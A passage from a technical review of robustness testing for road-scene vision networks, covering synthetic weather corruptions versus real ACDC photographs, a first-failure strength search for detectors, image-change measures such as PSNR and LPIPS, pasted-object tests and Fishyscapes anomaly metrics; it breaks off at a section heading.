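The lowest of the fifteen scores predicted the ACDC score slightly better than the mean did. From this and the first row, Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". They acknowledge that the proxy is not reliable for every type of corruption, and limit one version of the claim to comparisons between networks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, from the same group, repeats the claim based on the same comparison, so it adds no independent evidence.

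### How much a correlation of 0.759 tells a buyer

Scores on synthetic and photographed weather can correlate highly without being close. If a synthetic fog test overstated every network's score by 30 points, its scores would still correlate perfectly with those on real fog. Converting synthetic scores into real ones means fitting a line between the two, which requires labelled photographs of real fog.

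Even with such a line, the prediction would be imprecise. The typical remaining error is √(1 − r²) times the spread of the ACDC scores. For the mean of the fifteen corruptions this factor is 0.65, so knowing a network's synthetic score reduces the uncertainty about its ACDC score by about a third. For synthetic fog, the reduction is 6%.

The correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 26 networks. If the networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.89 for the mean of the corruptions and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. But six of the 26 are different sizes of SegFormer and five are different sizes of InternImage, so the true uncertainty is larger.

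Mixing network families may also inflate the correlation. If the newer networks scored high in both tests and the old ResNets scored low in both, the overall correlation would be strong even if the synthetic score predicted nothing within each group. The synthetic test would then still help a developer decide whether to replace an old ResNet, but it might not help one choose between two sizes of SegFormer.

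### Does the clean score do just as well?

A network that segments clean images well probably does better than others on both corrupted images and photographs of bad weather. If so, the corruption test might add no information beyond the clean score, which every developer already has. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well the clean score predicts the ACDC score, so their study doesn't rule this out.

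Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, with 40 networks trained on Cityscapes. They also generated new test images with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. They prompted it for scenes in fog, rain, snow or at night, and used an added network to make each picture follow the labelled outlines of a Cityscapes scene. The table shows how well the networks' scores on five sets of test images correlated with their scores on ACDC's fog photographs.

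| Test images | Correlation with real fog |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes with the standard fog corruption | 0.70 |
| Fog generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Cityscapes, unaltered | 0.78 |
| Cityscapes with physics-based fog | 0.82 |
| Fog generated by SDXL, a larger version | 0.89 |

Scores on the standard fog corruption predicted performance in real fog slightly less well than scores on clean images did. The difference of 0.08 is small for 40 networks, but a test that takes extra work should predict better than the clean-image scores that are already available.

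The partial correlation measures what the corruption test adds once the clean score is known:

r' = (a − bk) / √((1 − b²)(1 − k²))

Here a is the correlation between the corrupted score and the real-fog score, b is the correlation between the clean score and the real-fog score, and k is the correlation between the clean and corrupted scores. With a = 0.70 and b = 0.78, r' is 0.20 if k is 0.8, and practically zero if k is 0.9. Loiseau and colleagues don't give k, but a value in that range is plausible, since networks that do well on clean images tend to do well on corrupted ones too. The corrupted score may therefore add very little information about real-fog performance beyond what the clean score provides.

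The two studies disagree on how well results on synthetic fog predict results on real fog, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.349. Part of the gap could be chance, because the 95% interval for 0.70, based on 40 networks, extends down to 0.50 and the interval for 0.349 extends up to 0.65. The studies also tested different networks, and a correlation usually rises when the sample includes some very weak networks, so both values depend partly on which networks were tested.

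Scores on clean images are a poor guide to performance at night. In the study by Loiseau and colleagues, networks' scores on generated night images had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores on real ones, more than twice the correlation between clean scores and real night scores. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same main title, tested networks only on photographs, from ACDC and from Indian roads. SETR and Segmenter were among the best networks on ACDC, but they were no better than an old ResNet on the clean images of Cityscapes. Clean accuracy therefore can't explain their advantage in bad weather.

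In the same study, the error in mIoU roughly doubled from Cityscapes to ACDC for newer networks and tripled for the ResNets. The calibration error, which is the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, grew about fortyfold for all of them, and no mIoU correlation would reveal this. A system that uses confidence to decide when to slow down could fail in real fog even though its network ranks first.

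### Brightness is not night

The brightness corruption makes images brighter and isn't designed to model night. Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless paired it with night photographs and said the correlation was low because it models night poorly. The original code by Hendrycks and Dietterich adds between 0.1 (severity 1) and 0.5 (severity 5) to every pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. At severity 3, a typical Cityscapes pixel with red, green and blue values of 73, 83 and 72 becomes 140, 159 and 138, nearly twice as bright.

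The corruption therefore brightens the image, whereas nightfall darkens it. Brightening did little harm in the tests by Leipnitz and colleagues, although they added no more than 50 and severity 3 adds about 77. The correlation of 0.270 is almost no evidence about whether a synthetic night could work. A fair test would at least darken the images, and preferably add street lamps, headlights and sensor noise. The generated night images of Loiseau and colleagues suggest that a synthetic night can be a good guide.

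The mismatch for fog is harder to explain. It may arise because the standard fog corruption ignores distance. Results on ACDC fit this explanation. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition, IoU for people was 54 in fog and between 67 and 78 in the other three conditions. They suggest that people far from the camera lowered the score in fog. Loiseau and colleagues also found that physics-based fog, made with the method behind Foggy Cityscapes, predicted results in real fog better than the standard corruption did.

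The frost corruption, which blends a photograph of ice into the image, also does not vary with distance, yet it had a correlation of 0.680 with real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost may affect a network much as fog does. Alternatively, frost might be a better measure of general robustness. The match may also be luck, because fifteen corruptions and four weather conditions make 60 pairs, a few of which will correlate well by chance. Researchers would need to find the same match in an independent set of networks before using frost to test for fog. Rain has no counterpart among the fifteen corruptions.

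### Realistic images and useful rankings

Loiseau and colleagues measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A lower value means the sets are more similar. Unaltered Cityscapes images had a distance of 185 from ACDC's fog photographs and 195 from its snow photographs. Applying the standard corruptions raised the distances to 191 and 211, so by this measure the synthetic weather made the images less like real weather.

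The snow corruption had the highest correlation in the 2025 study, although according to the study it doesn't look like real snow to a person. For fog, the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were closer to the photographs than the physics-based fog was, with a distance of 163 against 183, but they predicted the scores less well. A tester therefore can't infer how networks will rank from how closely the test images resemble photographs, and has to check the rankings directly.

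Two studies from 2026 check only the images. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, edited Cityscapes photographs with a diffusion model and compared the results with ACDC. Their fog images had an FID of 137, compared with 164 for Foggy Cityscapes and 273 for SHIFT, a driving-simulator dataset. They present this as evidence that their images can substitute for real ones. But they describe the reference images as ACDC's photographs in normal conditions, and a low FID against clear-weather images would be weak evidence that the fog is realistic.

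*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, uses photographs of real bad weather to set the strength of its synthetic rain and snow. At each severity, selected image statistics must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same statistics in the photographs. This keeps the perturbation from being far too weak or far too strong, a safeguard that the standard corruptions lack. According to the paper, this check doesn't show whether the rankings of networks carry over to real weather.

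A synthetic test that ranks networks well overall can still be a poor guide to their performance on the classes that matter most. When Loiseau and colleagues analysed each class separately in fog, the correlation between results on generated and real images was 0.83 for trucks and 0.73 for cars, but 0.56 for pedestrians and 0.27 for riders. A carmaker therefore still needs real photographs to find out which network best detects cyclists in fog.

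## How strong a perturbation is, and where detection first fails

A score at severity 3 measures how well a detector performs at one setting of one program for perturbing images. A carmaker can't tell from it how dense fog can become before the car should stop relying on its camera, or whether severity 3 of fog is a milder test than severity 3 of noise. In 2026, two researchers at Oxford Brookes University worked on the first question by raising the strength of an effect until the detector's output changed. A group at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, worked on the second by measuring how much each severity step alters the image.

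### Searching for the first failure

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, tested four detectors with seven effects: fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. Each effect has a strength between 0, which leaves the photograph unaltered, and 1 (100%), the most the program can do. Let x_i be photograph x with the effect at strength i, and let M(x) be the detector's output, which here means one box and its class. Two outputs match if the class is the same and the boxes overlap by more than a set tolerance. The first failure is the lowest strength at which the output stops matching the one for the clean photograph:

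F(x) = min { i : M(x_i) does not match M(x) }

The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean of F(x) over all test photographs. Pettersen and Zhu adapted it from research on adversarial attacks, where a common measure of robustness is the size of the smallest change that makes a network fail.

The search for one effect goes as follows.

1. Run the detector on the clean photograph and keep its best box and the class.
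2. Apply the effect at a strength of 2.5% and run the detector again.
3. If the new output matches the old one, raise the strength by another 2.5 points and repeat.
4. At the first mismatch, record the strength and stop. If there is no mismatch up to 100%, record 100%.
5. Do the same for every photograph and take the average.

The detector's output on the clean version of each photograph serves as the reference, so nobody has to label the photographs. Here is how the search might go for three photographs in fog.

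| Photograph | Output on the clean version | First change | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A car, correctly labelled | The label becomes "truck" | 62.5% |
| B | A bush, labelled as a person | None | 100% |
| C | The left of two parked cars | The right-hand car becomes the best box | 5% |

The AFFC is (62.5 + 100 + 5) / 3, or 55.8%.

### Four detectors and a 70% fog limit

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 photographs. The table gives the AFFC in per cent and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across photographs.

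| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 ± 18.4 | 61.1 ± 27.5 | 59.0 ± 26.1 | 54.2 ± 25.1 |
| Rain | 62.1 ± 20.4 | 40.2 ± 23.9 | 39.4 ± 25.9 | 40.4 ± 20.9 |
| Snow | 36.5 ± 17.8 | 15.1 ± 17.7 | 19.3 ± 23.3 | 12.5 ± 20.1 |
| Shadow | 51.2 ± 3.8 | 19.5 ± 21.1 | 20.2 ± 25.3 | 10.4 ± 16.0 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 ± 13.6 | 52.7 ± 25.5 | 50.4 ± 29.3 | 54.5 ± 36.7 |
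| Brightening | 100 ± 0 | 25.0 ± 28.7 | 24.0 ± 31.5 | 16.5 ± 27.8 |
| Darkening | 98.8 ± 1.5 | 90.5 ± 24.2 | 88.6 ± 24.4 | 88.5 ± 27.5 |
| All seven | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN came first under every effect, usually by a wide margin. The half-point difference between the two YOLO models in fog is too small to be meaningful, because each average comes from 100 photographs and has a standard error of almost 3 points. The last column is hard to interpret because Detectron2 is a software library that contains many detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN.

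Pettersen and Zhu use the fog result to set an operating limit, concluding that Faster R-CNN should be expected to fail above 70% fog. But 70% is the average strength at which detection failed, so roughly half of the photographs failed at lower strengths. If the failures follow a bell curve, one photograph in twenty failed below about 40%, so a limit meant to protect pedestrians should be closer to 40%.

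The average can hide early failures even when it is high. Detectron2 averaged 88.5% under darkening, with a standard deviation of 27.5. Ninety photographs that fail at 98% and ten that fail at 5% would give almost the same two numbers. Pettersen and Zhu suggest reading the AFFC together with the standard deviation, but publishing a low percentile would be simpler.

### Training on synthetic weather

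In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that the university's autonomous racing team uses to find the cones along a track. The baseline had not been trained on synthetic weather and had an AFFC of 83.9% over the seven effects. Further training on images with all seven effects raised the AFFC to 89.6%. Two later versions, one trained with still more synthetic images and one with photographs of real bad weather, scored slightly lower but still above the baseline.

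The gains from retraining varied widely by effect. The AFFC rose from 65% to 92.5% under sun flare and from 86.7% to 100% under brightening, but by only 2 to 5 points under rain and darkness. In snow, the best retrained version reached 69.7%, below the baseline's 72.4%. Pettersen and Zhu see signs of diminishing returns and of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones.

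The evidence for forgetting is weak. A loss of 2.7 points on 100 photographs could be chance, and forgetting snow would be odd because the team included it in the training effects. The gains are also less impressive than they look because the same seven kinds of effect appear in both training and test, which Michaelis and colleagues forbid. The first retrained version also received extra images of orange cones, which were too rare in the original training set, so the synthetic weather may not account for all of the improvement.

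Across the two experiments, YOLOv5s scored 43.0% on the general photographs, and one trained on cones scored 83.9% before it was trained on any synthetic weather. An AFFC therefore depends heavily on the task and the photographs, and a buyer can't treat it as a fixed property of a type of network.

### What counts as a failure

Because the reference is the detector's own clean output, an error that stays the same when the image is perturbed counts as a success. Photograph B in the example scored 100% because the detector mistook a bush for a person in every density of fog. A program that drew the same box on every image would have an AFFC of 100% under all seven effects. Conversely, if slight brightening helps a detector correct a wrong label, the search records a failure. Testers could avoid both problems by leaving out photographs on which the clean output is wrong, but they would then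 need labels after all.

The search also checks only one box, although most road scenes contain several objects. A detector could lose every pedestrian and still pass, as long as its best box stayed on the same car. In photograph C, the detector still found both cars at 5% fog, but the search recorded a failure because the cars had swapped places in the ranking. If the search had followed the left-hand car and the detector had lost it at, say, 70% fog, the average for the three photographs would have been 77.5% instead of 55.8%. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that using only the best box may have caused errors.

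Swapped rankings may have contributed to the strange results for brightening. The detectors' average confidence hardly changed over most of the range, yet both YOLO models failed at about 25% on average. This could happen if they still found the objects but ranked them differently. Swapped rankings don't explain why the same models withstood far stronger darkening, however, so the cause remains unclear.

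### Recovery after the first failure

The search stops at the first mismatch, so it doesn't test whether the detector recovers at stronger perturbations. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then rose gradually. A detector may therefore fail in the lightest snow and work again in heavier snow. In that case, the level of the first failure is a cautious limit, but it doesn't separate safe conditions from unsafe ones.

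Whether failure is monotonic also affects how fast the search can be. If a detector that fails at one strength also failed at every higher one, testers could halve the range at each step and find the border in about six runs instead of up to 40. Suppose instead that a detector fails from 2.5% to 7.5%, works from 10% to 50%, and fails again from 52.5%. The step-by-step search records 2.5%. The halving search starts at 50%, where the detector works, so it tests only higher strengths and ends at 52.5%. Pettersen and Zhu leave open whether detectors fail monotonically, although their snow curve gives reason to doubt it.

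### What 100% means

The effects come from Automold, an open-source library for altering road photographs, and the percentages depend on how its code scales each effect. An article on Tencent Cloud reproduces part of that code. Brightening at strength c multiplies the lightness of each pixel by 1 + c, so 100% doubles it. Darkening multiplies it by 1 − c, so 100% turns the image black. An AFFC of 25% under brightening means the detector first failed at 1.25 times the original lightness, and 90% under darkening means it first failed at a tenth of the original lightness.

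The snow function converts its strength c into a lightness cut-off of 85 + 127.5c, on a scale from 0 to 255, and lightens every pixel darker than that. At a strength of 2.5%, the cut-off is already 88. This probably changes more than half of the pixels in a picture as dark as a typical Cityscapes scene, which would explain the sudden drop in confidence. The library offers three types of rain, from drizzle to torrential. In rain, the confidence of all the detectors fell abruptly at about 40% and again at about 60%, as one would expect if the program switched type at those points. Pettersen and Zhu also attribute these jumps to the effects rather than the detectors.

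The choice of strength scale can change which detector ranks as more robust. Suppose detector A first fails at 50% fog strength in both of two photographs, while detector B first fails at 20% in one and 70% in the other. A has the higher average, 50% to 45%. If we relabel the same fog by squaring each strength, A's failures move to 25% and 25%, and B's to 4% and 49%. B now has the higher average, 26.5% to 25%, although the images and detectors are unchanged.

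Stating limits in physical units would remove this problem. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) describes a program that draws rain at a chosen rate, from 5 to more than 300 mm per hour. A car could compare a limit in mm per hour with a weather report. For fog drawn with the haze equation, visibility is about 3/b, so a detector that first fails at b = 0.03 per metre fails when visibility drops to about 100 m. Pettersen and Zhu agree that their thresholds need this kind of calibration before anyone can use them.

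The darkening result shows that an uncalibrated scale can be very misleading. Pettersen and Zhu conclude from AFFCs of 88% to 99% that the detectors can work effectively at night. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes lost up to 62.9% of their performance at night. The two papers use different measures, but multiplying every pixel by 0.1 also imitates a real night poorly.

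### Measuring each step

Another remedy is to measure how much each setting changes the image, regardless of the number the programmer assigned to it. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (May 2026) did this for 59 functions at five steps each in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, using three measures to compare each perturbed image with its clean original.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the size of the pixel changes:

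PSNR = 20 × log10(255 / e)

Here e is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which Klingner and colleagues used as the perturbation strength. The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Halving e adds 6 dB. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 should give about 22 dB, and Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 dB for the first severity step of that corruption. At the fifth step the formula gives 8.4 dB, but they measured 10.6 dB because clipping at black and white makes the actual change smaller.

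The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images:

SSIM = (2μμ' + c₁)(2k + c₂) / ((μ² + μ'² + c₁)(σ² + σ'² + c₂))

Here μ and μ' are the means of the two windows, σ and σ' are their standard deviations, and k is their covariance, which is high if light and dark areas fall in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The index is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical images.

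Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what a trained image network computes from the two images:

LPIPS = Σ_l mean ‖w_l (f_l − f'_l)‖²

The features in layer l are f_l for the clean image and f'_l for the perturbed one, and the mean runs over all positions. Researchers fitted the weights w_l to people's judgements of which of two altered images looks closer to the original. Identical images score 0.

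These measures can disagree about which perturbation is stronger. By PSNR, the standard fog corruption changes an image more than Gaussian noise at four of the five steps. By LPIPS, noise is stronger at all five, with values from 0.33 to 0.66, compared with 0.21 to 0.40 for fog. Detectors on Cityscapes-C lost far more accuracy under noise than under weather, so LPIPS was the better guide in this case. Becker and colleagues warn against using any of the three to measure how hard an image is for a detector.

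### Two functions named Gaussian blur

One of the two Gaussian blurs comes from the corruption set that Michaelis and colleagues use, and the other comes from ARNIQA, a program that estimates how good an image looks to people. Both have five steps.

| Step | Corruption set, PSNR | ARNIQA, PSNR | Corruption set, LPIPS | ARNIQA, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
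| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A value of 50 dB here means no measurable change, so the first step of ARNIQA's blur does nothing. Its third step is about as strong as the first step of the other function, and its fourth is about as strong as the second. Two teams could therefore test the same detector with "Gaussian blur, severity 3" and report very different losses because they used different blur functions.

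SSIM doesn't follow this pattern. At step 5 the two blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS values, but 1 − SSIM is 0.03 for one and 0.39 for the other. Becker and colleagues probably computed the two SSIM columns with different settings, so it is safer to compare SSIM only within each set of functions.

Within a single function, a higher severity step doesn't always perturb the image more. Saturation has a PSNR of 20.8 dB at step 2 and 22.9 dB at step 3, so step 3 is milder. Elastic distortion changes the image more at steps 1 and 2 than at step 5. A detector's accuracy can therefore rise from one step to a higher one because the perturbation is weaker.

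### COCO-Degradation

Becker and colleagues then applied all 59 functions to the 5,000 COCO validation images, a test they call COCO-Degradation. The functions are the 15 standard corruptions, their four validation corruptions, 24 distortions from ARNIQA and 16 simulated camera failures, such as a damaged focus motor, a faulty memory chip or a bad cable. The main detector was YOLOv10-m, and they measured AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds.

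Becker and colleagues chart the percentage drop for each function and step. They conclude that equal steps from different sources did very different amounts of harm, and that the corruption set generally did more harm than ARNIQA's distortions at the same step. They also conclude that the camera failures often took effect abruptly and in ways that the other two sets don't reproduce. They ran three other detectors to check whether these trends hold across designs.

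The study compares the corruption set with ARNIQA by matching functions at the same step number, which its own results show to be unreliable. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference in harm to purpose, since corruptions are meant to stress a network and ARNIQA's distortions to span differences that people notice. But ARNIQA's blur takes three steps to reach the strength of the corruption set's blur at step 1, so at equal steps the corruption set's blur will do more harm whatever its purpose. A fairer test would match the functions by PSNR or LPIPS. The study's accompanying software can do this by choosing the step whose measured strength is closest to a common target, but the published results use the original steps.

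The ARNIQA functions, as Becker and colleagues ran them, also seem to have faults. Five of the 24, including impulse noise and colour shift, show 50 dB at every step, so they apparently left the images unaltered. JPEG compression shows 4.9 dB at its mildest step, a typical change of 145 grey levels per pixel value, whereas the corruption set's JPEG function changes the values by about 10. Linear contrast alternates between 0.9 dB, which almost completely destroys the image, and 37 dB, which barely changes it. Confusing a pixel scale of 0 to 1 with one of 0 to 255 could produce such numbers.

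If the detector runs used the same code, the results for ARNIQA's distortions are unreliable and could be too high or too low. The same doubt then applies to the February study by members of this group, which also found that the 24 distortions did less harm than the standard corruptions. Still, the measurements revealed faults that a tester with only the step numbers would have missed.

### Grouping by cause and by visible effect

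Becker and colleagues also sort the functions by where in the camera system the damage arises and by what it looks like. The four causes are the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing, and the transfer of data. The eleven visible effects include noise, blur, weather, wrong colours and missing resolution. They form twelve groups from the combinations of cause and effect.

Separating the cause of image damage from its appearance is useful because damage that looks alike can behave differently. Defocus depends on the lens and the distance to the object. Motion blur depends on speed and exposure time, so it gets worse when a car drives faster or the light fades. Smoothing by the camera's software is often the same everywhere in the image. A detector that works on images with Gaussian blur added by a program may still fail under any of these, and an engineer would fix each one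 differently.

However, the twelve groups are too coarse to provide this. Defocus, motion blur, zoom blur and Gaussian blur all fall into one group, attributed to the lens and sensor. The sorting also follows each function's documentation, with ambiguous cases settled by convention. The groups are still helpful as a checklist, because a tester can quickly see that the 15 standard corruptions include none from the data-transfer stage.

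### Human limits as a yardstick

Measuring a perturbation's strength does not determine how much of it a detector should withstand. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a detector should withstand any change that people don't notice, and any visible change that doesn't affect their ability to recognise the object. Each requirement specifies a transformation, a range of settings, and what should happen to each output. For example, if the image shifts to the left, the box must shift with it, but the predicted class and the box's size must stay the same.

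To find the range, a program tries one setting after another and uses an image-quality measure to estimate whether a person would see the difference. For a street photograph, Hu and colleagues calculated that Gaussian noise stays invisible up to a variance of 0.067. When they added noise with a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 labelled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the clean photograph. Their requirement compares the detector's output with its output on the clean photograph, so both changes count as violations, even though the second is an improvement.

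The variance limit of 0.067 can't be right if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in most such programs. The standard deviation would be 0.26, or 66 grey levels, which is severity 4 of the standard Gaussian noise and easy to see. Even a variance of 0.001 means a standard deviation of 8 grey levels, which people might notice in a clear sky. At that strength, one of Klingner and colleagues' networks kept only 61% of its clean score. A formula is evidently a poor substitute for human observers, and the Toronto group later ran experiments with people, beginning with the car images of 2022.

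*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended these experiments to 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then picked one of 16 categories. As in 2022, the researchers measured visible change by the information lost, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They chose the settings of each corruption at random, plotted accuracy against visible change, and took the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy over the whole range.

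Five fixed steps cover this range poorly. In ImageNet-C, the images with Gaussian noise covered 44% of it, with almost none showing a visible change below 0.5, and those with motion blur covered 33%. Using random settings, Shen and colleagues covered 87% for noise and 97% for blur. Gaps in coverage can reverse a ranking. One network trained on stylised images beat a close relative on ImageNet-C's noise but had the lower average over the full range.

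A network's index compares its accuracy curve with the human curve. The total area by which the network's curve falls below the human curve, ignoring stretches where it lies above, is divided by the area under the human curve, and the index is one minus the result. A network that is never worse than people scores 1. If people average 80% accuracy and the network's shortfall averages 20 points, the index is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75.

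None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three were more accurate than people only when the visible change exceeded 0.85, where people recognise little. The same three were at least as consistent as people throughout, meaning that they gave the same answer before and after the perturbation at least as often. A first-failure search also measures consistency, so a detector might do as well as a person in that search and still be less accurate.

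People did about equally well under Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise, so researchers can reuse human results from one of these noise types for the other three. They can't reuse network results this way, because networks performed better under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise.

These limits apply to naming the main object in a picture. A driver has longer than a fifth of a second but has to find a small figure at the edge of a busy street, and these experiments did not measure how much fog or blur people can tolerate in that task. To set limits for detectors, researchers would have to ask people to mark every pedestrian in street scenes at many perturbation strengths, which takes far longer per image than choosing one of 16 names.

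## Unfamiliar objects pasted into road scenes

Researchers can also test a network by adding an object to an image, such as an elephant in a living room or a sheep on a German street. Unlike fog, noise and blur, this leaves the image sharp. The original labels no longer apply to the pixels the object covers, so testers check either whether the network's output changes in the rest of the image or whether the network flags the object as unknown.

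### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested whether pasting an object into an image changes what a detector finds in the rest of it. Their program cut an object out of one COCO photograph along its hand-drawn outline and copied it into another. It then moved the object a few pixels at a time and ran the detector at each position, about a thousand times for a typical photograph.

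The main example used a Faster R-CNN with a large backbone, the most accurate of the five detectors tested. The detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book and labelled a real chair a couch, although the elephant touched none of these objects. The detector had learned the class "elephant" in training, so the object itself was familiar, though out of place.

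To measure how common this is, Rosenfeld and his co-authors matched the boxes before and after the transplant in 29 images and averaged their overlap, counting a lost box as zero. They classed a position as affected if the average fell below a threshold.

| Positions counted | Average overlap below 0.5 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Object covers at most 20% of any detected box | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
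| Object covers no detected box | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

The bottom row measures distant effects, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.99, moving a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by one pixel counts as a change, because the overlap is 99/101, or 0.98. At 0.5, the detector can lose one of five objects without the position counting as a change, because the average is still 0.8. At 0.95, that loss counts, but so do some harmless shifts, so 9% is probably the most useful of the three figures.

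Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is interference between features. A detector classifies an object from features that also contain information about its surroundings. In one test, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but when they also blacked out the background inside the box, the label changed to "cat". When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Although this is a single example, it shows that pixels well away from an object can affect its label.

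They also suspected that the pasted object's abrupt edges, which ordinary photographs don't have, contributed to the errors, but they did not repeat the test with softened edges. They copied objects within a single photograph to rule out strange combinations such as elephants and books. The network still made errors, such as labelling a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. But those copies had the same hard edges, so the study can't separate the effect of an unexpected object from the effect of the edges.

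### Distant effects of faint noise

In *Generating and Predicting Output Perturbations in Image Segmenters*, Bozoukov, Doan and Donyanavard (2025) looked for distant effects in two newer networks, YOLOv8 and DETR, by adding faint noise instead of an object to road photographs from KITTI. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 25 noise patterns, combined and altered them, and selected those that did the most damage with the least noise, placed as far as possible from any object.

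In one example, noise in the right part of the photograph made YOLOv8 miss the object furthest to the left. DETR, a transformer, missed more objects in the same photograph. This may be because its design relates distant parts of an image directly, but one photograph is weak evidence for a difference between the two types of network.

The study shows that distant effects are possible in these networks, but not how often they occur without a search. Its distance measure also seems flawed because, as described, it runs from the noise to the objects that the network still finds in the perturbed image. Noise directly on an object that has vanished from the output would therefore not count as close to it, and the search could classify a local effect as distant.

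Bozoukov and colleagues also trained small networks to predict which images noise would corrupt. The predictions were correct for 97% to 98% of images similar to the training set, but accuracy fell to 51% on images from other camera angles.

### Asking a network to flag the unknown

A segmentation network trained on the usual 19 Cityscapes classes has no class for tigers, so it may label a tiger as a person with high confidence. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tests whether methods built on such a network can flag the pixels of unknown objects. Each method gives every pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on those objects and low elsewhere. The simplest score is one minus the probability of the most likely class.

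Fishyscapes has three sets of images:

- FS Static pastes objects from twelve PASCAL VOC classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as sheep, sofas and aeroplanes, into Cityscapes images. Thirty images are public and 1,000 are hidden.
- FS Web does the same with objects from the internet. The plan was to replace them every three months, so that developers could not tune their methods to a known set.
- FS Lost & Found consists of real photographs of small obstacles on streets and in car parks, 100 public and 275 hidden, from the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues removed scenes in which the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both.

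Developers submit a program instead of predictions, so the organisers can run old methods on new objects.

### ROC area on rare pixels

Unknown objects usually cover little of the image, which makes the area under the ROC curve misleading. Suppose an image has 1,000,000 pixels, of which 1,000 belong to the object, and a method flags 95% of the object's pixels and 2% of the others. It then flags 950 pixels correctly and 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 wrongly. The total of 20,930 flagged pixels is about 21 times the object's area, so precision is only 4.5% and F1 is 0.09.

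The ROC curve for this method passes through the point with a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a true-positive rate of 0.95. If straight lines join that point to the two corners of the plot, the area beneath them is

ROC area = (1 + 0.95 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.965

This looks excellent because each rate is a share of its own group. The false-positive rate divides the 19,980 false alarms by almost a million background pixels. Precision compares them with the 950 true alarms:

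precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the object's share of the image, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. The value of p does not affect the ROC area, but it greatly affects precision.

| Object's share of the image | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.965 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% | 0.48 | 0.965 |
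| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% | 0.89 | 0.965 |

Blum and colleagues therefore rank methods by average precision (AP), computed here over pixels instead of boxes. They also report the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), which is the share of background pixels that a method flags when the cut-off is just low enough for it to find 95% of object pixels. In the example, FPR95 is 2%.

FPR95 also does not account for the object's share of the pixels, so a score of 2% can still mean too many false alarms for the method to be useful. However, it measures performance at a cut-off where the method misses little, which a safety engineer needs, while the ROC area also includes cut-offs at which the method flags half the road. AP complements FPR95 by showing how far false alarms outnumber correct detections.

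The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two methods. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, list ROC area, AP and FPR95 for the public Lost & Found images. SML has a slightly higher ROC area than RbA, 96.9% against 96.4%. But RbA has a much higher AP, 61.0 against 36.6, and a better FPR95, 10.6% against 14.5%.

### Hiding the cut

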